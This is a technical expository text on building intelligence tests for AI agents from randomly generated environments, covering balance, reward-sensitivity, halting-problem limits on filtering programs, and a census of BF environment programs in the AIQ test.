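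A robot that always presses button 1 beats chance without looking at the balls, since none of the four arrangements puts the black ball in cell 1. A robot that looks for the white ball earns 1 in every cycle. If all six possible arrangements occurred equally often, always pressing the same button would average 0, and a robot would have to look at the balls to beat chance.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure an environment's discriminating power, or how well it separates agents, by comparing agents in pairs. For an environment with one agent at a time, and with all agents weighted equally, their formula gives the average difference in expected reward between two different agents. The three fixed-button robots and the random one form six pairs, and only the robots on buttons 2 and 3 tie. If any difference counts as 1 and a tie as 0, the discriminating power is 5/6. If the size of the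 difference counts, it is 5/12. With only the robots on buttons 2 and 3, the same environment would score 0.

### Four environments that fail

Small changes to the three-button game produce an example of each failure:

| Change to the game | Reward-sensitive? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| Every press earns 0. | No | Yes |
| A coin toss decides whether a press earns 1 or −1. | No | Yes |
| After the first press of button 3, all later rewards are 0. | No | Yes |
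| White earns 0, empty −1/2 and black −1. | Yes | No |

With the constant reward, all agents tie. The random reward is more misleading because it produces different scores. Over 100 cycles the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, so one agent may well finish at 0.1 and another at −0.1. A second run would be as likely to reverse their order as to preserve it.

In the game with the dead end, a random agent first presses button 3 in cycle three, on average. In a test of 100 cycles, it then spends about 97 in a state where nothing it does matters. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call such states heaven or hell situations and count them as a loss of efficiency, since the tester spends time on cycles that give almost no information. If the dead end gave a reward of 1 per cycle instead of 0, scores would differ widely, but mainly because of how soon each agent happened to enter it.

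Agents rank in the same order in the hostile world as in the original game. The hostile world's rewards are the old ones minus 1, then halved, so random pressing earns −1/2 and perfect play earns 0. This offset causes trouble when a tester combines environments, because perfect play here earns only as much as random play in a balanced world. The offset cancels out in comparisons between agents that face the same sample of environments, but not in an adaptive test like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's, which gives different agents different environments. A benevolent world, in which random behaviour earns a positive total, causes the same problem by raising scores instead of lowering them.

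The AIQ test balances the whole class of environments rather than each one. A random bit determines whether to reverse the sign of a program's rewards, so a program that would give random agents negative reward on average has an even chance of giving them positive reward instead. Random agents therefore score zero on average across the test, even though many individual programs still give them positive or negative reward on average.

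These failures are easy to miss, even in a tiny game. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a game with a row of cups, each black or white. Each button changes the colour of one cup, and in every cycle the environment also changes one, taking the cups in turn. The agent earns 1 when all the cups are white, −1 when they are all black, and 0 otherwise. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider it easy to see that such games are reward-sensitive and balanced. But each cycle makes two colour changes, so the number of white cups after both is either always odd or always even. If the rewards depend on that number, a game with four cups that starts with one white can never reach all white or all black, and the agent always earns 0. A game with three cups that starts with one white can reach all white but never all black, which makes it benevolent. The game is balanced only on average over its random starting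 colours.

### What the conditions leave out

A balanced, reward-sensitive environment can still be trivial. In the BF program `,+..#`, action 3 always earns the top reward of 100. The rewards for the five actions, divided by 100, lie between −1 and 1 and add up to zero, and every choice affects the reward immediately. Yet an agent that tries each action once and then repeats the best one averages a scaled reward of 0.95 over 100 cycles. One of the simplest environments that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present, a small machine with a fixed reward for each state, also has a single action that the agent should repeat forever.

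*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) analyses an environment by running a population of policies in it and examining how their performance varies with their complexity. The test case is elementary cellular automata with agents added. Such an automaton is a row of two-valued cells, and each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. An environment in which the simplest policies already earn top rewards can't show what a more capable agent would do.

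An environment can also meet both conditions and be far too hard. Suppose it computes each reward, 1 or −1, by scrambling the full history of actions as thoroughly as a good cipher would. Different actions lead to different rewards, and a random agent earns about zero, but so does every agent that cannot break the cipher.

The conditions apply to each environment separately, so a sample can still contain near-copies of the same game, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also count as useless. They also wanted to require diversity within an environment, so that different actions usually lead to quite different situations, but considered this extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formalise.

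Some tasks that people care about violate both conditions. A car steered at random soon crashes, which makes driving a hostile environment, and after a bad enough crash no steering makes any difference. Many board games violate both conditions too. For the 90 games already written for a general game-playing competition, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose running random agents repeatedly, adjusting the scores until those agents average zero, and checking the games for dead ends. In a game of fixed length, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the best strategy. Removing a dead end means changing the rules or the scoring, as in draughts, and that can change which moves are best.

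## Can a generator filter out programs that never answer?

No generator can do this exactly. A filter that kept every program that always replies and discarded all the others would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. A tester can still remove every program that might fail to reply by also discarding some that always reply, and in practice must choose which of those to lose.

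### The halting problem

If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does. But a program that is still running after a billion steps may stop at the next step or never. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* mentions a 7,780-bit program that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Showing that this program runs forever takes a proof of the hypothesis, because no finite run can show it.

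Individual programs can yield to reasoning, but Turing's proof rules out a method that works for all of them. Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes any program and any input, and correctly reports whether the program stops on that input. Then a short program D could use H as follows:

1. Read the text of a program p.
2. Use H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input.
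3. If H reports that p stops, loop forever. If H reports that p does not stop, stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it stops, and stops at once if H reports that it never stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Programs without input are no easier to filter, because a programmer can write the input into the program itself. Below, M stands for any program without input.

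### Environments that defeat a filter

Suppose an environment runs a program M before its first reply and then plays the repeat game, in which pressing the same button twice in a row earns a reward. This environment is valid exactly when M stops, because otherwise the first reply never comes. Building it takes only a few lines of code around the text of M, so anyone with an exact filter for valid environments could use it to find out whether M stops.

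If such an environment works, a tester can confirm it by waiting for the first reply. Waiting is not enough when an environment does new work in every cycle. Suppose q is a program that takes a whole number as input, and the environment runs q on the number *n* in cycle *n* before it replies. This environment answers forever only if q stops on every whole number. After a million replies, the tester knows only that q stops on the first million whole numbers.

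In fact, no procedure can even list the valid programs, if the list has to contain all of them and nothing else. Suppose there were such a list, E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, and assume for simplicity that none of the environments involves chance. Consider an agent that always presses button a, and write down the rewards it would get:

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | **1** | 0 | 0 |
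| E₂ | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| E₃ | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| New environment | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In cycle *n*, the new environment computes the reward that Eₙ would give this agent in that cycle, then gives 0 if that reward is 1, and 1 otherwise. The calculation always finishes because Eₙ is valid, so the new environment is valid too. But it differs from each Eₙ on the list in cycle *n*, so the list was not complete.

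The same argument applies to any generator, including a random one, because a tester could list everything it might produce by working through all possible sequences of coin flips. Every generator therefore either produces some programs that fail to reply or leaves out some computable environments.

Even if an environment always replies promptly, a generator cannot always tell whether the agent's actions will keep affecting its reward. Suppose an environment runs the program M one step per cycle, saving M's memory between cycles. While M is running, button a earns 1 and button b earns −1. Once M has stopped, every press earns 0. Each reply takes little computation, and a random agent's expected total is zero. If M never stops, the agent's choice matters in every cycle, but if M stops at step 5,000, nothing the agent does afterwards changes its total. The environment is therefore reward-sensitive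 only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

Reversing the order of the rewards produces an environment that gives no reward until M stops and rewards the right button from then on. With a long enough horizon, this environment is reward-sensitive only if M stops. Together, the two constructions show that a tester can't list all the reward-sensitive programs, or all the others. Either list would let the tester confirm that M never stops, by waiting for the matching environment to appear on it. By also running M, the tester could confirm that it stops if it does, and so solve the halting problem.

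In 1953, Henry Rice proved a more general theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, provided that some computable functions have the property and others lack it. For example, Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, notes that it may be impossible to find out whether a strange-looking program correctly checks C++ code for syntax errors. An environment program computes a function from the agent's actions to replies, so Rice's theorem also rules out exact filters for balanced environments and for those that separate two given agents. The theorem concerns what a program computes, not how long it takes, so it doesn't rule out filters based on time.

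### What a finite test can check

A real test ends after a certain number of cycles. Over 10 cycles with 5 actions, an agent can act in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different ways. If the environment doesn't involve chance, a tester can try them all. Many of these sequences begin alike, and the tester needs to compute their shared replies only once, so the whole check takes 12,207,030 replies. If each reply takes at most 1,000 steps, the total is at most about 12 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage.

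Besides testing validity, comparing the totals shows whether the agent can still affect its reward at each point within the ten cycles. The average over all the sequences is exactly a random agent's expected total. An environment that stops responding to the agent when M halts at step 5,000 would correctly pass, because the agent's actions matter for the length of this test.

The tester has to limit both the number of cycles and the time for each reply, because an environment that runs M before its first reply is already undecidable in a test of one cycle. Even with both limits, checking every action sequence soon becomes impractical. Twenty cycles allow about 95 trillion sequences, and 100 cycles about 8 × 10⁶⁹. If the program draws random symbols, every draw multiplies the number of branches again. Legg and Veness ran their agents for up to 100,000 cycles in each environment, which is far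 too many to try every sequence.

### The limit of 1,000 steps

For the AIQ test, Legg and Veness first run each program on the reference machine and discard it if it needs more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle. About nine programs in ten stay within this limit. Legg and Veness note that a tester could also choose a reference machine on which endless programs are rare or easy to recognise, but some would always remain.

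An accepted program may still loop forever when another agent acts differently. A tester can handle this by returning a default reply, such as a reward of zero, whenever the program runs out of time. Every program then produces a valid environment, though in some the agent will mostly see the default reply.

By the argument about lists above, the generator had to exclude some computable environments, and the step limit excludes those that need a long calculation before they can reply. A chess opponent that looks several moves ahead would not fit into 1,000 BF steps, and neither would an environment that tests large numbers for primality from scratch in each cycle.

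Less obviously, applying one limit to all programs excludes some computable environments, however long the programs may be. The AIQ test runs a program from its first instruction in every cycle. In 1,000 steps the program can read at most 1,000 input symbols and visit about 1,000 cells of the work tape. With five possible symbols, there are only finitely many ways to turn what it reads into a reply and new contents for those cells. The number is huge, but there are infinitely many computable environments.

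The environments that remain depend on what memory carries over from one cycle to the next. Legg and Veness put the agent's earlier actions on the input tape, but do not say whether the work tape keeps its contents. If the work tape starts blank each cycle, a program can use only the input symbols it can read in 1,000 steps. If the agent then always presses the same button, after about a thousand cycles the program reads the same symbols every time and gives the same reply forever, apart from any random symbols, so it could not, for example, keep track of the primes. In principle, though, a tester could work out everything about such an environment, because it has only finitely many states.

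If the work tape keeps its contents but the pointer goes back to its starting cell, the program gains some memory, but only a limited amount, because it can never reach a cell more than 1,000 places away. If the pointer also stays where it was, the program can use more and more of the tape as the test goes on. A single environment can then carry on a calculation of any length, up to 1,000 steps at a time, and the tester has no finite set of states to search.

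A limit on steps per cycle still allows universal computation if the tester pauses the program after each reply and later resumes it at the same instruction. The program can then spread any calculation over many cycles, replying in each one. Environments that run M a little further in each cycle would all fit under one limit, and no algorithm could determine which of them are reward-sensitive. AIQ instead restarts the program in every cycle, so a larger M needs a higher limit, and no single limit admits all these environments. Even with pausing, a 1,000-step limit would exclude any environment that needs more steps than that to compute its next reply.

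### Charging for time instead

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe charge an environment for slow replies, much as the C-test charges a letter series for running time. Their complexity measure, Kt^max, adapts an idea of the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a test of *n* cycles it comes to

$$Kt^{max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p}\{\, l(p) + \log_2 t_{max}(p, n) \,\}$$

Here *p* ranges over the programs that produce the environment μ, $l(p)$ is the length of *p* in bits, and $t_{max}(p, n)$ is the longest *p* takes to reply in any of the first *n* cycles, whatever the agent does. If *p* never gives one of these replies, $t_{max}(p, n)$ and the sum are both infinite.

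Doubling the time of the slowest reply adds one bit to an environment's complexity, the same as making the program one bit longer. If a tester admits all environments with a complexity of up to 30, a 10-bit program can take up to 2²⁰ steps per reply, or about a million. A 20-bit program can take 1,024 steps, and a 29-bit program can take 2. The program that gives the minimum isn't always the shortest. If a 20-bit program takes 2⁴⁰ steps to work out something that a 35-bit program looks up in 2⁵ steps, the complexity is 35 + 5 = 40 rather than 20 + 40 = 60.

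With a ceiling of 30, a tester can check in finite time whether a given program qualifies, although trying all action sequences takes as much computation as before. Raising the ceiling admits more environments, and every environment that is valid for *n* cycles eventually qualifies. This preserves universality in a sense that a fixed limit of 1,000 steps does not. Slow environments are still possible, but rare. If the tester weights each environment by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, one whose slowest reply takes a million steps gets about a millionth of the weight that its length alone would give it.

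Without the restriction to *n* cycles, Kt^max could be infinite even for an environment that always replies. One that tests each cycle number for primality from scratch, for example, takes longer and longer to reply, with no upper limit. A finite Kt^max for the first *n* cycles does not guarantee a reply in the next one.

### Does the typical random program cause trouble?

The programs in these proofs are contrived, so hard cases may rarely come up when a generator draws programs at random. Valmari considers testers that can output "yes", "no" or "I don't know", but never a wrong answer. One of them runs a program of *n* symbols for up to 9 to the power of 9ⁿ steps. It outputs "yes" if the program stops, "no" if the program returns to exactly the same state, and "I don't know" otherwise. Such a tester would suit a generator, which can discard every program that gets an "I don't know".

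Turing's proof implies that every tester of this kind leaves infinitely many programs undecided. For any one program, though, some tester gives the right answer, because somebody can always add that answer to an existing tester. The important quantity for a generator is the share of programs that a good tester leaves undecided.

For one common kind of Turing machine, this share shrinks to nothing. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, fill in the machine's table at random and let the number of states grow. Some machines are easy to judge from the table alone. A machine with *n* states has 2*n* rows, and in each row the next step is one of the *n* states or a halt. The share of machines with no halting row is therefore

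$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n}$$

The share of random machines with no transition to a halting state falls from about one in six at five states towards 1/e², or about 13.5%, as the number of states grows. These machines can never halt, whatever kind of tape they use.

The other machines need a different argument. Hamkins and Miasnikov use a tape that has a left end but extends infinitely to the right. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation ends. In a machine with very many states, the first steps nearly always lead to states the machine has not visited before. The generator filled in the row for each state independently, so while the states are new, the head follows a random walk, moving left or right with equal probability. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off the left end with probability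 1.

Half of these machines fall off at the first step. In very large tables, 11 in 16 fall off by the fifth step and 92% by the hundredth. So a tester can run a machine until it falls off, halts or repeats a state, and this settles almost every case. The result depends on large tables, however, because the random walk describes a machine only until a state repeats. It takes nearly 6,400 steps for 99% of the walks to fall off, so a table with fewer states than that is too small for the argument to cover 99% of machines.

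This theorem is of little use to a generator, because the filter would reject almost every program. It works only because nearly every machine's head falls off the end of the tape before the machine produces an answer. The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, or if the machine may continue after trying to move past the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov called this dependence on the model unsatisfactory and left the case of the two-way tape open. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen still described it as open in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015).

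### Trivial programs can dominate a language

Valmari invented a language, SpaciousC++, to show how easily such results arise. If the first half of a SpaciousC++ program consists of spaces, the rest runs as ordinary C++. Otherwise the program halts immediately. The language can express everything that C++ can, since a programmer can put enough spaces in front of any C++ program. But almost all random SpaciousC++ programs halt immediately, so a tester that only counts spaces is almost always right. Valmari based the example on work by Nancy Lynch, who showed in 1974 that different ways of numbering programs can make the share of hard cases approach 0, approach 1 or swing between the two.

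Real languages have similar quirks. Most long strings of characters don't compile as C++ programs. If a tester counts those strings as programs that never halt, the halting problem becomes easy for almost every string. The same happens in BF if unmatched brackets count as errors. Comments also distort the result, since they make up much of most long C++ programs but don't affect what the programs do. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result".

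Once such quirks are removed, the share of hard cases no longer shrinks to zero as programs get longer. Valmari proves this for comment-free C++ programs that read their input from a file. Among BF programs without input, the share that never halt and leave the tester undecided also stays above some positive level. For any tester, some BF program defeats it, much as D defeats H. Adding instructions that have no effect turns this program into many longer ones that behave the same way, and these make up at least a fixed share of the programs of every greater length.

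That share may be too small to matter. In the C++ case, Valmari's proof guarantees only that it exceeds 1/256 to the power of *s* + 1, where *s* is the size in bytes of the program that defeats the tester. If that program takes 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed share is about 10⁻²⁴¹¹. A generator could run for the lifetime of the universe without drawing such a program, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the true share is any larger.

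Bienvenu and colleagues exclude languages like SpaciousC++ by considering only optimal machines. On an optimal machine, the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than on any other machine. SpaciousC++ breaks this rule by halving the useful part of every program. On every optimal machine, any algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least a fixed share of programs, once the programs are long enough. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices.

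The proof uses the number *H* of programs of up to *n* bits that stop. Anyone who knew *H* could run all these programs side by side until *H* of them had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. They could then print a string that none of these programs outputs. If *H* had a description much shorter than *n* bits, this procedure would itself be a program of up to *n* bits that prints the string, which is a contradiction. Suppose an algorithm for predicting which programs stop is wrong about only one program in $2^d$. Counting the programs it classifies as stopping gives an estimate of *H* that takes about *n* − *d* bits to correct, so *H* can be described in roughly *n* − *d* bits. This is possible only if *d* stays below some constant that doesn't depend on *n*.

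### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

Any step limit relies on the assumption that a program still running after a long time will probably run forever. Calude and Stay showed that, for any *k*, one can compute a time after which a program that is still running has a chance of less than $2^{-k}$ of ever halting.

Calude and Stay's result depends on treating a program's halting time as a random draw from a distribution they choose in advance. Very late times are improbable in any such distribution, so late halting is improbable too. Valmari summarizes the proof in much the same way.

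A second result of Calude and Stay doesn't need the assumption. A program of *N* bits, plus an instruction to count its own steps, is a short description of the time at which it halts. Most large numbers have no short description, so a program that runs for very long can halt only at the few times that have one, and these get rarer as time goes on. This limits when programs can halt, but not how many halt late. The wait is also impractical, because the threshold for a 20-bit program is more than 2 trillion steps and roughly quadruples with each further bit.

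Bienvenu and colleagues count programs instead of times, and ask how long a tester must wait until at most one program in $2^k$ is still running but will eventually halt. The answer is roughly the busy beaver number of *k*, the longest running time of any halting program of up to *k* bits. Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no formula can give the step limit needed to keep the share of programs that halt after it below a given level. Calude and Stay can compute their waiting time because it refers to the distribution they assumed.

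Estimates of how many programs halt vary just as much with the machine. On a universal machine with a prefix-free language, the share of *N*-bit strings that halt tends to zero. This is because a long random string nearly always begins with a complete shorter program, and so isn't a program itself, not because it loops forever. Calude and Stay show that on other universal machines the share stays above zero. In the simplest example, the first few bits of a program select one of all possible machines, and some of those halt on every input. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that on an optimal machine the share has no limit. If it had one, that limit would provide an estimate of *H*, and *H* would again have too short a description.

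William Langdon and Riccardo Poli studied random programs on an architecture closer to that of an ordinary computer. Calude and Stay report that about 1/√*N* of the programs of length *N* halt on that machine, which is about one in 10 at length 100 and one in 100 at length 10,000. A rough calculation gives the same figure. A program that jumps at random among *N* instructions visits about √*N* of them before it returns to one it has already used, and after that it often loops. Each jump has about a 1 in *N* chance of landing at the end of the program, so over √*N* jumps the chance of halting is about 1/√*N*.

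### Long programs and coin flips

Most of these theorems describe what happens as programs grow without limit, and they give all programs of the same length equal weight. But a generator that draws programs by coin flips produces mainly short ones. A theorem by Valmari fits this case better. It covers languages in which the computer ignores everything after the end of the program, just as a BF generator leaves anything after `#` to the next draw. If the programs take no input, then for any failure rate above zero there is a tester that achieves it. The tester looks up the answers for all programs below a certain length, which account for nearly all the draws.

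In BF, with ten equally likely symbols, 99% of unfiltered random programs have at most 43 instructions before the `#`. A complete table of which ones answer would need about 10⁴¹ entries, and no algorithm can fill in such tables for every length. A step limit is a crude substitute, but it seems good enough for the AIQ test. When Legg and Veness raised the limit above 1,000 steps, they saw no measurable effect on the agents' scores.

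## How many random programs make a usable environment?

In the AIQ test's version of BF, at most about one random draw in seven yields an environment in which the agent has to do more than find one good action. Most of the other draws never read the action or never write a reward. A few take too long to respond, and many of those that do respond give either random rewards or a fixed reward for each action. The one-in-seven estimate combines a calculation about raw draws, a figure from Legg and Veness, and a census of 200,000 programs in Vadinský's *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018).

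### Two draws in three fail before they run

Suppose the generator draws all ten symbols with equal probability and ends the program at the first `#`. Whether the program contains both the comma and the full stop it needs to turn an action into a reward then depends only on the order in which `,`, `.` and `#` would first appear if the generator kept drawing. Six orders are possible, all equally likely:

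| Order | Does the program contain both? |
|---|---|
| `,` then `.` then `#` | Yes |
| `.` then `,` then `#` | Yes |
| `,` then `#` then `.` | No |
| `.` then `#` then `,` | No |
| `#` then `,` then `.` | No |
| `#` then `.` then `,` | No |

So one draw in three contains both instructions.

Legg and Veness don't give the probabilities of the symbols, but Vadinský's census is consistent with their being equally likely. If they are, `#` comes after both `,` (read) and `.` (write) in 1/3 of programs, and after `,`, `.` and `%` (random) in 1/4. Among programs that contain a read and a write, 75% should therefore also contain `%`. Vadinský found it in about 76%.

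The programs that pass are longer than average. The generator needs an average of 10/3 draws to reach the first of the three symbols, 5 more to reach the second, and 10 more to reach the `#`. That makes about 17 instructions before the end mark, compared with 9 for a raw draw. Requiring a read and a write therefore mainly removes the shortest programs, which are the most common under the universal distribution.

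### What syntax errors would cost

None of these losses come from syntax, because the calculation treats every string as a program, including strings with unmatched brackets. An interpreter that rejected unmatched brackets would lose far more. A string with balanced brackets is either empty, or starts with some other instruction followed by a balanced string, or starts with a matched pair of brackets that has a balanced string inside it and another after it. If *w* is the combined probability of the other instructions allowed, the total weight *M* of all balanced strings satisfies

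$$M = 1 + wM + 0.01\,M^2$$

where 0.01 is the probability of drawing one opening and one closing bracket. Multiplying *M* by 0.1, for the final `#`, gives the probability that a draw parses:

$$B(w) = 5\left(1 - w - \sqrt{(1-w)^2 - 0.04}\right)$$

With all seven other instructions allowed, *w* is 0.7 and about 38% of draws parse. Leaving out the comma or the full stop lowers *w* to 0.6, and leaving out both lowers it to 0.5. The share of draws that parse and also contain a read and a write is therefore

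$$B(0.7) - 2B(0.6) + B(0.5) \approx 0.382 - 0.536 + 0.209 = 0.055$$

A single rule about one pair of symbols reduces the share of usable draws from one in three to one in 18.

Ordinary languages have many such rules. A standalone C program, for example, has to define a function called `main`. In random text made of the 95 printable ASCII characters, the chance that those four letters appear in order at any given position is about 1 in 81 million. The text around them would also have to form a function, close its brackets and declare every name it uses.

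A generator can avoid nearly all of these failures by building programs from the grammar instead of drawing characters. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* uses a formal grammar for a small register machine in which every program must end with a HALT instruction. It also replaces each program with a canonical one that behaves identically, so fewer programs need to be run. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) designed a BF-like machine on which every string is a valid program, in the narrow sense that it runs without syntax or memory errors and stops with an output of limited length.

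### Answering in time

Legg and Veness report that about 90% of programs stay within 1,000 steps and "halt with output for each cycle", but they don't say which programs they counted. The figure can hardly cover all raw draws, because if the symbols are equally likely, half of those contain no full stop and so never produce output. If it covers only programs with both a read and a write, about 30% of raw draws halt within the step limit with output for each cycle.

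The share of programs that finish in time reached 90% only after the write limit was added, which ends a cycle once a program tries to write too many symbols. In Vadinský's census, about 9% of the accepted programs are certain to trigger this rule, and a further 22% may. Some of these would stop without it, such as `,...#`, which writes three times and ends. Others, such as `,+[.]#`, would write forever for most actions. If all 31% were of that second kind, the share that finish in time would fall from 90% to about 62% without the rule, so the true figure for an unmodified machine lies between the two.

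The rule matters less on machines with longer observations, because a program then has to write more symbols before it exceeds the limit.

Vadinský found some kind of endless loop in about 2% of the programs that passed the checks. Legg and Veness delete the empty loop `[]`, but Vadinský notes that they don't consider nested loops or more complex forms.

### How Vadinský classified 200,000 programs

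The 200,000 BF programs were too many to read one by one, so Vadinský searched for patterns in their text. He had proposed this method in an earlier paper (Vadinský, 2018), where he repeated Legg and Veness's experiments. The method starts with what he calls a semantic class, a plain description of what a group of programs does, such as "the agent's reward is always random".

One syntactic class of such programs in BF has the form `a%p.z#`, where `a`, `p` and `z` are pieces of code. `a` must not write anything or end the program early, `p` may contain only plus and minus signs, and `z` can be anything. The `%` puts a random symbol in the cell, `p` shifts it by a fixed amount, and the `.` writes it as the reward. Because cell values wrap round, the shifted symbol is just as random as the original.

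Finally, he turned the form into a regular expression, a search pattern that standard text tools can apply to the whole sample:

`^[^\[\.]*%[\+\-]*\..*#`

This pattern matches, from left to right, the start of the program, any symbols except an opening bracket or a full stop, a `%`, any number of plus and minus signs, a full stop, anything, and the end mark. For example, it matches `%.,#` and `,+%-.#`.

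The pattern misses `%>+<.,#`, which moves to the next cell, changes it and comes back before writing. The reward is just as random, but the pointer movements don't fit the pattern. Infinitely many programs can produce the same behaviour, so no finite set of patterns will catch them all. Regular expressions also can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so the estimates for loops are the least reliable. Vadinský therefore treats each percentage as a likely, approximate lower bound on the share of programs in the class.

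### What the programs do

His sample came from the original AIQ generator with five symbols, and all the programs in it had already passed the filters for reading, writing and time. Other settings gave similar results.

| What the program does | Example | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is always random | `%.,#` | 17% |
| The reward always depends trivially on the action | `,+.#` | 34% |
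| The reward can sometimes depend trivially on the action | `+[,.>]%.<#` | 11% |
| The observation is always random | | 5% |
| The observation always depends trivially on the action | `,+.,.#` | 8% |
| A certain action starts a certain process | `,[>++<[+]]>.#` | At most about 50% |
| The read instruction is only part of pointless code | | 9% |

These shares can't be added up, because one program may belong to several classes. For example, the reward of `%+.,..#` is always random, its plus sign has no useful effect, and its observation is the action it reads. It also exceeds the write limit, because it has instructions to write three symbols.

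The two largest reward classes can't overlap, because a reward that is always random can't also always depend trivially on the action. Together they account for about 51% of the sample. All agents can expect the same score in the random class, and in the trivial class an agent only has to try each action and then stay with the best one.

Some of the remaining programs mix a simple rule with noise. Vadinský's example `%[.],+.#` starts by drawing a random symbol. If the symbol is 0, which happens one time in five, the program skips the loop, reads the action, adds 1 and writes the result as the reward. Otherwise the loop writes the random symbol as the reward. With rewards in equal steps from −100 to 100, the four nonzero symbols give an average reward of 25. An agent that always chooses action 3 averages 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40, and an agent that acts at random averages 20. The gap between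 them is 20 points, compared with 100 for the same rule without the noise. Vadinský found that such programs are rare.

In `,+[%.].#`, the agent's action determines whether the reward is random. Action 4 wraps round to 0, so the program skips the loop and always gives a reward of −100. Any other action leads to a random reward. The agent only has to learn to avoid action 4, or to always choose it if the test has reversed the signs of the rewards.

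The most promising class is programs in which a certain action starts a process. How much skill they require depends on whether the work tape keeps its contents between cycles, which Legg and Veness do not specify. In the table's example, `,[>++<[+]]>.#`, any action other than 0 adds 2 to the second cell, and the program then writes that cell as the reward. If the tape starts blank in every cycle, action 0 always gives a reward of −100 and every other action gives 0, so this is another trivial game. If the tape keeps its contents and the pointer returns to its starting cell, the agent can raise the second cell to 4 by taking any other action twice. It can then take action 0 forever and receive 100 in every cycle, which is better than any agent that always takes the same action can do.

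Vadinský's examples are consistent with a tape that keeps its contents between steps. He lists `.,#` among the programs whose reward depends on the action, although it writes before it reads. If the tape were blank at the start of every step, its reward would always be −100, but if the tape keeps its contents, the reward depends on the previous action.

With a blank tape, many programs would also give a constant reward. The reward cannot vary if the first full stop comes before any comma, `%` or opening bracket. If all symbols were equally likely, this would apply to 30% of the programs that contain a read and a write. Vadinský's chapter does not mention this class of programs.

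### Long programs that do little

Many programs in the census also contain code that has no effect. About 74% soon overwrite the result of an instruction, as in `+,`, where the comma replaces the value that the plus sign changed. In the census, 36% add to or subtract from a random symbol. About 13% contain a loop that can never run because it comes directly after another loop, which ends only when the cell is zero.

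An environment program of 44 symbols that Vadinský (2016) shows in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, a set of lecture slides, has several of these faults:

`+[[[+>]<<.,<%->]%,>-<],+[+>.,.%]+>.%%....<+#`

Near the middle, `%,` draws a random symbol and immediately replaces it with an action. Towards the end, `%%` draws two random symbols and keeps only the second. If the program reaches its last five full stops, the write limit stops it at or before the third, so the final `..<+` never runs.

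Such code gives a program what Vadinský calls "a false sense of complexity", since the AIQ test goes only by program length.

### One draw in seven

Applied to 1,000 random draws, the figures so far give this sequence:

| Requirement | Draws left |
|---|---|
| Counts as a program | 1,000 |
| Contains a read and a write | 333 |
| Answers in time | About 300 |
| Does not always pay at random | At most about 250 |
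| Does not always pay by a trivial rule | At most about 150 |

The second row assumes equally likely symbols, and the third assumes that the 90% figure refers to programs with a read and a write. The last two rows are upper limits because the patterns miss some programs. The final 150 also include programs whose reward is sometimes trivial and programs whose reward is mostly noise.

Programs rejected early use little computation. A generator can check for a comma and a full stop almost instantly, and a program that fails the time limit uses only about 1,000 steps. Uninformative programs use far more, because the tester can't identify them until agents have run in them, in some experiments for 100,000 cycles. Vadinský points out that putting more effort into the sample makes sense because testers can reuse the programs for many agents.

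### Cleaning up the sample

Vadinský extended the generator in two ways. The first extension, SEP-ext, removes pointless code. The original generator deletes pairs such as `+-` and `><` in a single pass, so it can turn `>+-<` into `><` and leave that pair in the program. SEP-ext repeats the deletions and also deletes new patterns from the census.

Deleting instructions that look useless can change how a program behaves. In `,+,.#`, the second comma overwrites the value read by the first, but the first still advances the input tape by one symbol. Without it, the program would respond to a different action, so Vadinský kept such reads.

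SEP-ext reduced the share of programs with overwritten code from 74% to 23%, and the share with pointless changes to a random symbol from 36% to 2%. Agents' average score also differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of 0.3, in runs of 100,000 cycles. Tidying the code alone should not have changed the scores. Vadinský concludes that SEP-ext changes the environments themselves, possibly making them better at distinguishing between agents, and advises against comparing its results directly with those of the original test.

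The other extension, SDP, discards programs whose reward is always random. (One sentence of the chapter has "observation" instead of "reward", but the stated purpose and the results concern rewards.) Vadinský generated a new sample of 200,000 programs with both extensions:

| | Original sample | With SEP-ext and SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always random | 17% | 4% |
| Reward always trivially dependent on the action | 34% | 41% |
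| Total | 51% | 45% |

Most of the random programs disappeared, but trivial programs replaced many of them, so the combined share of the two classes fell by only six percentage points.

Average scores rose by 8.7 points in runs of 100,000 cycles, which Vadinský takes as evidence that SDP works. Having fewer programs with random rewards would account for a rise of about this size, because those programs contribute about zero to an agent's average. Raising the share of other programs from 83% to 96% multiplies the average by about 1.16, which would add 8.6 points to a score of 55. The scores of good and mediocre agents would rise in the same proportion, so the increase shows that the test wastes fewer runs on noise, but not that the remaining programs are any better.

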